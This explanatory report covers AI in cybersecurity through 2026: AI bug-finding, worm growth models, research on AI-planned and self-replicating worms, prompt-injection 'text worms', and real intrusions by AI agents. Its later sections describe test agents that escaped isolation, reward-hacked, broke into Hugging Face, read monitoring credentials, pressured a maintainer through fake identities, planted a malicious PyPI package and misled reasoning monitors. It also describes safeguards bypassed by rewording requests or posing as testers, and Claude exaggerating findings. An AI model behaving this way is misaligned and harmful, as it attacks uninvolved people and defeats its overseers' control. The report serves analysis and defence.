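Several groups are trying to reduce the workload of maintainers. Wolf and Cochran's *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (2026) describes a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft in which checking reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six projects. Athena, a coalition of two dozen companies, merges duplicate reports and writes patches. By June it had processed over 20,000 findings and produced more than 2,000 patches across 500 projects, according to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026). With about one patch for every ten findings, there is still a lot of sorting to do, but a tested patch leaves a maintainer with much less work than a warning does.

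### Who gains

Defenders have two advantages. They can scan their code before they release it, whereas an attacker usually has to wait for the finished product. And when they repair a flaw, the fix protects everyone who installs it. Once Mozilla had fixed its 271 flaws, any attacker who had been counting on one of them had to find another way to attack people with an up-to-date browser. If a program contains a limited number of serious flaws, a defender with a good enough model could eventually remove most of them.

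That hope depends on defenders and attackers finding the same flaws, and there is a little evidence that they would. Anthropic's ledger listed about 1,650 findings as duplicates in November, which VulnCheck attributes to other people finding and fixing the same flaws while Anthropic's reports sat waiting. If VulnCheck is right, separate searches do overlap, and each repair removes a flaw that attackers might also have found. A flaw left in a queue is also unlikely to stay secret.

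VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. It took this as a sign that the danger had been exaggerated, but the evidence is weak because a defender reported these flaws, often with a patch available by the time of publication, so one would expect attackers to make little use of them. The count also excludes any flaws that attackers have found with AI and kept to themselves.

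Devices can also stay vulnerable long after developers patch a flaw. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used in billions of devices, that would have let an attacker convincingly fake a bank's website. The library's developers have patched it, but a router or camera is protected only after its manufacturer includes the patch in an update and the owner installs it. Some manufacturers have gone out of business, and some owners don't know that their device contains software. Industrial controllers are often harder to update, because installing an update may mean stopping the plant.

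*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, thinks AI favours attackers for a deeper reason. An exploit either works or doesn't, which gives an AI agent the clear signal it needs to improve its next attempt. Defenders have no such signal, since a quiet week may mean that the network is safe or that nobody has noticed the intruder. Mistakes also do more harm to defenders. An attacker whose exploit fails can try again, but a defender who installs a bad patch may shut down the business, as happened to thousands of organisations after the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024. A person therefore has to approve each defensive step, which delays defenders but not attackers.

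This argument is strong for defending live networks but much weaker for the hospital's programmer, who can test a repair on a copy of the website and gets a clear signal when the exploit stops working. The AI Cyber Challenge rewarded that kind of repair, and machines did it well. So AI probably helps defenders most with software that has an active maintainer and updates automatically, and helps attackers most against organisations that patch late or run equipment nobody maintains.

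Data on actual attacks is still limited. Through the summer of 2026, software makers issued patches at record rates without a comparable rise in attacks. In early November the NCSC's chief, Richard Horne, said that the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, had received patches for more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had still not seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks.

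The UK cyber agency gave no figure for the rise in AI-driven attacks, and some of it may come from existing attackers adopting new tools. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency also said none of the weaknesses involved were new. Attackers were using cheap open models and ready-made hacking software to reach known flaws faster. For now, unpatched machines seem to matter more than undiscovered flaws, and a better bug-finding model does not protect a machine whose owner never installs the patch.

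## How self-spreading malware works and what AI adds

A *worm* is malware that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. Its spread isn't limited by working hours, as it would be for an intruder attacking machines one at a time, and one release can reach computers its makers have never heard of. Older worms carried a fixed list of ways to break in, so owners who closed those ways were mostly safe. In 2026 researchers built experimental worms that use an AI model to work out a separate attack on each machine.

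### The growth of a worm

A worm finds another machine, breaks in, copies itself there and starts the copy, which then does the same. Each newly infected machine attacks others, which is why worms can spread so fast.

Suppose that *N* machines are vulnerable and *I* of them already have the worm. Let β (beta) be the number of machines that one copy infects per second at the start, when almost every vulnerable machine is still free. The number of infections then grows at the rate

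dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N)

βI is the number of new infections there would be per second if every target were uninfected. The bracket is the share of vulnerable machines that are still uninfected. Early on, the bracket is close to 1, and the number of infections doubles every 0.69/β seconds (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2). Later, most attempts hit machines that already have the worm, and growth slows to zero as *I* approaches *N*.

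The Slammer worm of January 2003 provides real numbers for estimating β. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software and sent itself to random internet addresses. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that it infected at least 75,000 machines and that each copy tried about 4,000 addresses a second in the early phase. The internet then had about 4.3 billion possible addresses, so roughly one in 57,000 belonged to a vulnerable machine. Dividing 4,000 by 57,000 gives a β of about 0.07 per second. At that rate, each copy found a new victim about every 14 seconds, and the number of copies doubled about every 10 seconds.

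| Time since release | Infected machines, according to the equation |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 66 |
| 2 minutes | 4,100 |
| 3 minutes | 60,000 |
| 4 minutes | 74,700 |

*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the real worm doubled every 8.5 seconds. The small difference makes sense if there were more than 75,000 vulnerable machines, because a random address would then have hit a vulnerable machine more often. After about three minutes, the copies' traffic clogged the networks they depended on. The equation leaves out this congestion, and Slammer took up to 10 minutes to infect 90 percent of its targets.

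Although Slammer contained no instructions to do damage, its traffic alone led airlines to cancel flights, put cash machines out of service and disrupted the emergency-call centre in Bellevue, Washington. Many network operators began blocking it within an hour, but by then it had infected almost every machine it could.

Microsoft had released a patch well before the outbreak. Patching gives a worm like Slammer fewer targets and also slows its spread. If owners had patched 90 percent of the machines in time, only 7,500 targets would have remained, and the worm, which tried addresses at random, would have hit one a tenth as often. The number of copies would have doubled every 100 seconds instead of every 10.

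### How worms left their targets

Stuxnet's makers, widely believed to be the United States and Israel, wanted to wreck centrifuges at an Iranian uranium-enrichment plant. The plant's control computers had no internet connection, so the program had to spread by USB stick and over local networks to reach them. A program that spreads this way can also go wherever else people take their USB sticks and laptops. Stuxnet reached roughly 100,000 computers, most of them in Iran.

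Stuxnet did little harm elsewhere because it checked for the plant's particular equipment before damaging anything. It also stopped spreading on a preset date, 24 June 2012. This partly answers the doubts raised in Arizona about limiting such weapons, but Stuxnet's makers had detailed knowledge of their target's equipment, which the makers of Fisher's weapon would lack.

The WannaCry worm of May 2017 used an exploit that the US National Security Agency had developed for a flaw in Windows. Somebody obtained the exploit and published it, and hackers whom the US and British governments link to North Korea built it into a worm that locked files and demanded a ransom. Within days WannaCry had locked hundreds of thousands of systems and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. Estimates of the total cost run from hundreds of millions of dollars to about $4 billion. The worm checked a web address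 before doing anything else and stopped if it got an answer. A security researcher limited the damage by registering that address after he found it in the code.

NotPetya used the same exploit a month later. Its makers, whom both governments identified as Russian military intelligence, hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. Foreign companies with offices in Ukraine also used the software, and the worm spread around the world through their internal networks. It cost about $10 billion worldwide, including hundreds of millions each for the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck.

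Microsoft had patched the Windows flaw in March 2017, two months before WannaCry. The exploit failed on any machine with the patch, and WannaCry had no other way to spread. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, argue that patching a finite set of flaws has so far been enough to interrupt a worm's spread. NotPetya does not fit that claim well, because it also spread by collecting passwords from infected machines and using them to log in to others, including fully patched ones. A single infected computer with an administrator's password in its memory could therefore bring down a well-patched network.

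### A worm that plans each attack

Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto, tested whether a worm could work without the fixed list. They took an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one data-centre GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI models, and gave it no extra training. They wrote software around it that divides an attack into stages, keeps notes and makes the model abandon an approach after repeated failures. The model examines a machine, guesses at a weakness, writes an attack and revises it based on the result. The paper withholds the details that would help someone rebuild the worm.

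The test network had 33 virtual machines that imitated servers, office computers and smart devices running Linux or Windows. Each had at least one weakness of a kind real intruders use, either a published software flaw or a mistake such as a default password. The researchers released one copy of the worm, left it alone for seven days, and repeated this 15 times. On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained elevated control of 23.1 machines and started new copies of itself on 20.4, or 62 percent of the network. Some runs produced seven generations of copies.

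The worm gained control in 44 percent of its attempts. In two thirds of the failures, it targeted the right weakness but its attack code was badly written. Once in control, it copied itself 88 percent of the time. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, puts the success rate of a full attack at about 37 percent. Repeated attacks made up for much of this unreliability, since a machine that resisted one copy would probably be attacked by another. If five attempts each had an independent 37 percent chance of success, at least one would succeed 90 percent of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because the easy machines fall first, and the worm slowed down as only difficult ones remained.

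Guan and colleagues also prepared three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model was trained. The worm could look up published advisories, and it took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. This is probably the most worrying result, because such a worm can exploit a new flaw in the weeks before owners install the patch, without its makers having to supply the exploit.

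The worm was very slow, however. It consulted its model hundreds of times for each target and took about five days to reach half the network. AI therefore raises *N*, because the worm can use any weakness its model can work out, and lowers β, because working it out takes time. The growth equation didn't fit the results well, since growth was linear at first, not exponential. Thirty-three machines may be too few for an exponential phase to show, and we can't infer from the experiment how the curve would look on a network of 30,000.

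Guan and colleagues describe the worm as self-sustaining. It is designed to install its model on any infected machine with a suitable GPU, and copies on weaker machines send their queries there. In the seven-day runs, however, a shared pool of GPUs ran the model because the researchers had only 30 GPUs. They tested installation only in separate trials, where it succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts. They acknowledge that a worm relying on the GPUs of infected machines might spread more slowly.

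The worm several times rewrote its own code after a failed attempt, although nobody had told it to. This is a problem for the off switches suggested in Arizona, because a program that edits itself may remove or break a switch in its own code. The Toronto researchers put their containment outside the virtual machines, where the worm couldn't reach it, but someone who releases a weapon on the internet has no such outer layer.

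### Copying the model as well

A month earlier Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, had tested the step handled by a shared pool in the Toronto runs. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told AI agents to break into a server, copy an entire model onto it and get the copy running. They counted a run as a success if the copy answered questions.

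| Model | Type | Runs without a refusal | Working copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Closed | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Closed | 36 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Closed | 47 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Closed | 36 | 12 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Open-weight | 47 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open-weight | 48 | 16 (33%) |

The closed models copied Qwen's parameters because they have no access to their own. The percentages exclude runs in which a model refused the task. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused 77 times out of 124, so its nine copies amount to 7 percent of all its runs. But refusals offer little protection, because rewording the request often got around them and anyone can train them out of an open-weight model.

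Breaking in was easier than producing a working copy. Claude Opus 4 took full control of the server in all 36 runs but produced only two working copies. Nine months later, Opus 4.6 produced 29. All the models in the table are now well behind the best ones, so a current model could probably do better on the same task.

In a separate demonstration, the researchers started Qwen3.6-27B once on a server in Canada. It copied itself to a server in the United States, and its copies spread to Finland and then India, using a different flaw at each step. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes. This shows that such a chain is possible, but not that it is likely. With Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the success rate was 19 percent at the first server, 9 percent at the second and 6 percent at the third. If each copy had only one try, about one in a thousand attempts would produce an unbroken chain of three.

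Both teams relied on data-centre GPUs, which most computers don't have. An Anthropic study, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), tested whether household gadgets could be used instead. The researchers split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 television boxes that cost about 55 dollars each. The model ran at 0.39 tokens (fragments of words) a second, as Saxton (2026) notes in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*. At that speed, a plan of 1,000 tokens takes 43 minutes.

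Anthropic also released a worm on eight simulated Android devices. With GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, it reached all eight in four of five trials. Small models could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. A worm built on a small model might double only every few days, but nobody could switch it off from a central point.

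Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, called the experiment "engineered to succeed". He pointed out that the researchers had explicitly told the programs to spread and had left the devices without a password. The first point matters if the concern is an agent that decides to spread by itself, but a criminal would give the same instruction. The missing password is a better objection, and Zhou and Freeman treat their result as an upper bound. Still, many real devices are barely better protected. In 2016 the Mirai malware, which used no AI, took over hundreds of thousands of cameras and routers by trying factory-set passwords.

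### Worms made of text

Another kind of worm spreads between AI assistants without breaking into any computer. It is a message containing instructions that an assistant mistakes for its owner's. The assistant follows them and copies the text into messages it sends, and the assistants that read those messages do the same. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi demonstrated this with email assistants in 2024. Their worm targeted AI models and spread through them, whereas the Toronto worm used a model to plan attacks.

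In *AI Agents Can Infect Each Other*, researchers at Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL found that such instructions can also pass between AI agents through stored notes and shared files. Some survived 20 handovers. A brief warning in the agents' standing instructions cut transmission to almost nothing, even against more than 150 variants evolved to defeat it. This is encouraging, but it helps only where someone has added the warning.

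A text worm doesn't need a stolen GPU, because each victim's assistant carries out its instructions, and patching the operating system doesn't stop it. What the worm can do depends on the assistant's permissions. It can leak or forward messages through an assistant that can only summarise email, and could do far more damage through one that can make payments or run commands.

### Would anyone notice?

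The blue team in Arizona argued that defenders would detect an AI weapon because it would need so much computing power and communication. The experiments of 2026 count against the claim about computing power. A model that can plan attacks fits on one GPU, which Air and colleagues estimate rents for one or two dollars an hour. A company with hundreds of GPUs might not notice an attacker using one.

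An AI worm still leaves much larger traces than its predecessors. The Slammer worm fit in a single 404-byte packet. The AI model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B takes up about 119 gigabytes, roughly 300 million times as much, and would need 16 minutes to cross a one-gigabit office connection at full speed. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, security experts predicted that moving that much data across a monitored company network would look suspicious. Copies without a GPU must also keep sending queries to copies that have one. This activity would stand out at a law firm, but less at an AI company, where engineers move files of that size and start new model servers every day.

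Nobody knows whether defenders would catch such a worm in practice, because none of the three experiments included defenders. The Toronto network had no antivirus or other active security software, and nobody to remove the worm. Every machine was vulnerable and could reach all the others. Palisade's servers each had one easy flaw and stored login details where a successful break-in would reveal them, and the agents received the address of their target. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, said such test environments are often "like soft jelly", according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. He thought even a medium level of monitoring might make the outcome look far less scary.

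The Toronto worm's makers deliberately gave it no way to hide. It left recognisable traces that a real attacker would try to conceal, such as the use of the same stolen passwords on one machine after another. This lack of stealth made the worm look less dangerous, and the lack of defenders had the opposite effect. Nobody has measured either effect, so the 62 percent figure is not an estimate of what would happen to a real company.

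The worm's slowness may help defenders less than it seems to. Air and colleagues cite the security company Mandiant's finding that the median time to detect an intrusion is 10 days. At the pace of the Toronto runs, the worm would control half the network after five days.

Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, told The Guardian that we are rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. But according to the study he co-wrote, the main obstacle to this outside the laboratory is probably a shortage of GPU servers that are both reachable and easy to break into. The agents in the study never had to search for such a server. The most capable models would also need much more hardware than the Qwen models did.

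The hardware requirement is an even greater obstacle for Fisher's weapon than for ordinary criminal malware, so on this point the blue team's argument holds up better for the weapon it was about. A sealed military network may contain no suitable GPU, and a copy inside it can't query a model outside. The weapon would have to bring a model small enough to run on whatever machines it finds, and in Anthropic's tests the small models still failed to complete the full cycle.

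### Defences that still work

Dividing a network limits how far any worm can spread, however it gets in. If the 33 machines in Toronto had been in three groups of 11 with no route between them, a worm that started in one group could have infected at most 11. Organisations can't separate their departments so completely, because people need to share files and systems. But they can check the identity and permissions of whoever makes each connection, an approach called *zero trust*. A password stolen from the accounts department then gives access to fewer systems elsewhere.

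Finding and cleaning infected machines adds a term to the growth equation:

dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N) − γI

Here γ (gamma) is the share of infected machines that defenders clean per unit of time, and a cleaned machine can be infected again. If γ is larger than β, the worm dies out. Slammer's β was 0.07 per second, so to stop it defenders would have had to clean each machine within 14 seconds on average. Moore and colleagues concluded that only automatic defences could respond to a worm that fast.

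A worm that doubles every three days has a β of about 0.23 per day, which gives defenders an average of 4.3 days to clean each infected machine if they are to stop the spread. People can work at that speed if they notice the worm promptly. If they take 10 days on average, the worm settles at about 57 percent of the vulnerable machines. Defenders do better if they also fix the weakness that let the worm in, because this removes the machine from *N* until the worm finds another way in.

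Patching is still worthwhile. The Toronto worm failed in more than half of its attempts even though every machine had a weakness, and each weakness an owner removes leaves it fewer ways in. But a patch doesn't fix a default password or a badly configured server. Guan and colleagues suggest that organisations use AI to search their own networks for such mistakes before an intruder does.

Owners of GPUs can watch for model servers that nobody remembers starting and for GPU activity they can't explain. Cleaning infected GPU machines first should slow the Toronto worm, because copies on weaker hardware depend on them. It won't necessarily stop the worm, which redirects its queries to any GPU machine it still controls.

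Copies of important data also need to be somewhere the worm can't reach. NotPetya destroyed all but one of Maersk's domain controllers, the servers that manage access to its network. The company recovered using the remaining one, in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected before the worm arrived.

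## Intrusions carried out by AI agents, with and without orders

The experimental worms of 2026 attacked only machines that researchers had set up for them, but AI agents have also broken into the systems of real companies and governments. In some cases spies told them to do it. In others, the agents were being tested on their hacking skills and attacked organisations that had nothing to do with the test.

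### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that somebody was using its programming agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful.

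People chose the targets. Claude mapped each network, looked for weaknesses, and wrote and tested attack code, working on several targets at once. An operator had to approve the move from exploring a network to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords to get further into the network, and which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes on the review.

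Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. If so, and if a shortage of skilled people was limiting the group, the same staff could run five to ten times as many intrusions. But the estimate measures labour, and the human operators still made nearly all the important decisions. Forrester, a market research firm, judged for similar reasons in *Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act* that the attack "wasn't quite autonomous".

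Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work. The operators got round this by claiming to be security staff testing a client's defences, and by splitting each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Most of their tools were free programs that security testers routinely use.

Claude also often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up, reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery. The operators had to check everything, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. This obstacle is probably smaller now, since the best models of late 2026 can take over a well-protected test network without anyone checking their work.

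At the campaign's peak, Claude was handling several requests a second, and the sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, the company banned the accounts and warned the victims. It could do so because the group was using a model on Anthropic's own servers.

### The campaign of July 2026

A later campaign seems to have needed less supervision. In the first four days of July 2026, suspected state-linked operators used AI agents to take over 85 user accounts and copy more than 2,500 personnel records, according to Paubox, an email security company citing The Register. The agents then attacked suppliers and at least seven energy companies. CBINEWS's *自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线，关键基础设施安全拉响警报* (2026), a Chinese trade press article, adds that the operators built their system from open-source agent software, attacked in 12 waves and ran up to eight specialised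 agents. Their victims included a government email system and a nuclear safety regulator.

Investigators pieced this together from the operation's own documentation, an archive of 1,395 files. The researchers described the campaign as near-autonomous. Neither article states how much of the work humans did or which attacks failed, and both are second-hand, so this campaign is less well established than the one Anthropic reconstructed from its own records.

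Neither article says whether the model was open-weight as well, so it is unclear whether a supplier could have closed the attackers' account.

Other reports from 2026 describe real intrusions involving agents. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the European Union's institutions, lists a separate campaign, probably linked to China, in which attackers used Claude Code and the Chinese model DeepSeek against government systems in Afghanistan, Thailand and Taiwan. TrendAI's *APT Activity Roundup 2026* (2026) mentions an agent that explored a network and moved through it by itself. Mishcon de Reya's *Monthly Cyber Threats Report* (2026) covers a ransomware attack that an agent carried out from start to finish.

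Most intrusions by AI agents are familiar crime and espionage done faster. The Five Eyes intelligence alliance expects AI to amplify existing threats more than to create new kinds of attack, according to Mishcon de Reya. Similarly, Verizon figures quoted by Paubox show that fewer than 2.5 percent of observations of AI-assisted malware development involved a technique with at most one known precedent.

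### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the same month, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model it had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 problems built from real software flaws, and an agent solves one by producing a working exploit. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work so that it could measure the most the models could do. It had also isolated the agents from the internet.

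The isolation failed. Some of the agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers and broke in to get them. The table follows the technical report OpenAI published in August, except for the date of the eviction, which comes from *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
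| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff decide that the test needn't stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal software service, and shuts it down |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July | Agents run their first commands on a Hugging Face server |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was behind it |
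| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate what agents are doing in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's live servers and gained full control of at least one machine. They went from a single server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions, according to Tech Wire Asia (2026).

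OpenAI let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, study the agents' behaviour. Redwood counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most did neither.

The agents copied four private code repositories, passwords and keys, and some private data, including solutions to the test. One of them proposed a change to Hugging Face's own source code, but the change never reached the live service. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents separately attacked OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Staff later removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created.

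Hugging Face noticed the intruder and went to the police before OpenAI knew it was responsible. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. The alert two days later was about activity inside OpenAI, and investigators linked it to the break-in only when they found Hugging Face passwords among the files the agents had saved. If the agents had not also been active in OpenAI's own systems, the company might have taken much longer to discover its responsibility.

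### Why the agents did it

OpenAI's explanation begins with *reward hacking*, in which a model in training earns the reward for a right result without doing the work. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program that it could query but not see. It found a way to reach the hidden original, copied it and received the reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI reviewed one training run behind the research model and found that this kind of unauthorised probing became more common as training went on.

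Persistence made the cheating worse, because the longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to test the limits of its isolation and find the agents' message board. The test's 898 problems included 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the problems that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved problem was nearly 50 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

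Messages then drew in other agents. One agent found 14 publicly exposed Hugging Face logins and posted them where agents working on other problems could use them. Agents that read the board often left their own task to help with a search others had begun. In experiments by Anthropic and EPFL, instructions had spread in much the same way through shared notes.

The account is convincing about the causes, and OpenAI supports it with its training records. It is less convincing when it describes the incident as an outlier produced by a rare combination of events, because by July that combination was no longer rare at OpenAI. Agents had been exchanging notes and reaching the internet since May, and an alert in June had led staff to the message board.

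### The attack on a software maintainer

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, Britain's AI Security Institute discovered that agents in one of its own tests had been attacking real people. The agents did not have to escape to do this, because the institute had deliberately left internet access on. The models' hacking safeguards were also disabled, as usual.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model newer than Mythos Preview, took 17 of them. Those 17 occurred in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

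The exercise was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. The agent also left public notes for other agents doing the same exercise, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

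The attacks had begun three days before an alert about unusual data leaving AISI's systems. AISI stopped every run within about an hour of the alert. It found no resulting harm, but thought only human vigilance had prevented harm in several cases. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had made the exercise look impossible by permitted means, but that can't fully explain the agent's behaviour, because it also misbehaved in some runs where it had the instructions it needed. Nobody had told the agent to leave real people alone, which AISI hadn't previously thought necessary for models trained to behave well.

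If Mythos 5 attacked its targets because it mistook them for part of the simulation, better information might correct the behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the exercise in a simulated copy. The model often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, but the reasons it gave didn't support that conclusion. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

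Anthropic had by then found four break-ins by its own models during hacking tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left it open. In one test, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password from one of them to enter a security company's database. When Anthropic reran parts of this test with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

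Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model stopped as soon as it worked out that its target was real, but this may have been luck, because the model usually kept attacking when Anthropic reran the test from various points.

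### How orders change an attack

| | Ordered attack | Unordered attack |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | The operators want intelligence, money or disruption | The agent is trying to finish an assigned task |
| Choice of target | People usually choose it in advance | The agent attacks whatever seems to hold the answer |
| Stopping point | The operators have what they want or lose access | The agent finishes, runs out of time or computing budget, or meets someone who stops it |
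| Who can halt it | The operators, or the model's supplier if it hosts the model | The organisation running the agents, once it notices |

In both kinds of attack, the victim can remove the intruder from its own network, but an attack that nobody ordered is harder to anticipate. An energy company or a ministry can guess which foreign intelligence services might be interested in it. Hugging Face became a target because it stored the answers to a hacking exam, a risk few security teams would have considered.

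Spies usually want to keep their access for months or years, so they avoid breaking things. An AI agent that only needs an answer has less reason to stay in a system, but also less reason to avoid damaging it.

Attacks that nobody ordered should be easier to stop, because the agents run on computers whose owner wants them to stop. Even so, OpenAI took until 25 July to halt all training and use of the research model, and on 29 July it found another model from the same family still running. In an ordered attack with an open-weight model, the operators don't want to stop it, and nobody else has the access to do so.

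An agent can also exceed its orders during an attack. Suppose a spy tells an agent to get into one company, and the agent breaks into ten of its suppliers on the way. The approval points in the 2025 campaign would probably have caught this. But they also slow an operation down, so a group that wants more speed has a reason to remove them.

### What kept the damage small

None of these attacks is known to have come near the damage or casualty thresholds in California's law. However, the Hugging Face break-in arguably matches the conduct the law describes, since agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control.

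One reason is that the agents and their operators mostly wanted to read information, which didn't require destroying anything. The victims also noticed fairly soon. Hugging Face removed the intruders in two days, and a volunteer maintainer rejected code that didn't look right. The investigators reported no case of an agent copying its own model onto a victim's machine, as the experimental worms had done. OpenAI and AISI could therefore end the attacks by shutting down their own computers.

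To cause a catastrophe, an attack would have to spread from its first victim to a great many others, most likely through software that other people install, as NotPetya did. Hugging Face and PyPI distribute files that people worldwide download and run, and Mythos 5 twice tried to get malicious code into software that others use. Fifteen installations did limited harm, but the same code in a popular package could have reached thousands of organisations before anyone examined it.

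An operator or agent would also need a reason to cause damage on that scale. The operator might want to disrupt a country, or the agent's task might be easier if a system is down. And the agents would have to run on machines that their owners can't or won't switch off.

An attacker can deliberately choose an open-weight model, a widely used program and a destructive goal. In an accident, these conditions would have to coincide by chance. Ordered attacks therefore seem more likely to cause a catastrophe, even though the unordered ones of 2026 were stranger and got more attention.

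### A warning, or a fault in the tests?

The case that test conditions led to the attacks nobody ordered is fairly strong. All of those described here happened during hacking exercises in which developers had removed the usual safeguards and told the models to attack something. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, many of them from other kinds of work, and found no other incident as serious. In early experiments, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when the models had the instructions and software that its customers use.

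Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of the safety group Apollo Research, who called AISI's experiment "good science and reasonable practice", although he thought it should have had purpose-built monitoring from the start. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the magazine that people had lumped together different failures. OpenAI's agents had found a way out, faulty set-ups had connected Anthropic's and Meta's to the internet, and AISI had opened the connection on purpose. He said that in all these cases nobody was monitoring the agents.

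OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, but the staff on call let the test continue. Monitoring would have helped only if someone had been ready to stop the test in response to an alert.

A model's reasoning can also mislead monitors. Anthropic tested new monitors that read this reasoning after the event, and they would have missed the PyPI attack because they misclassified the environment as simulated, based on Mythos 5's reasoning. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, caught such behaviour reliably.

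A hundredfold reduction is large, but its effect depends on the number of agents. If the same reduction had applied to the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, about seven would have remained. They would have had far less help from one another and might have failed. A company that runs millions of agents would still have to expect a few such attempts.

Newer models may behave better. In Anthropic's simulated copy of a hacking test with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models attacked only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement.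 If awareness explains it, the results are weak evidence of how these models would treat a real target.

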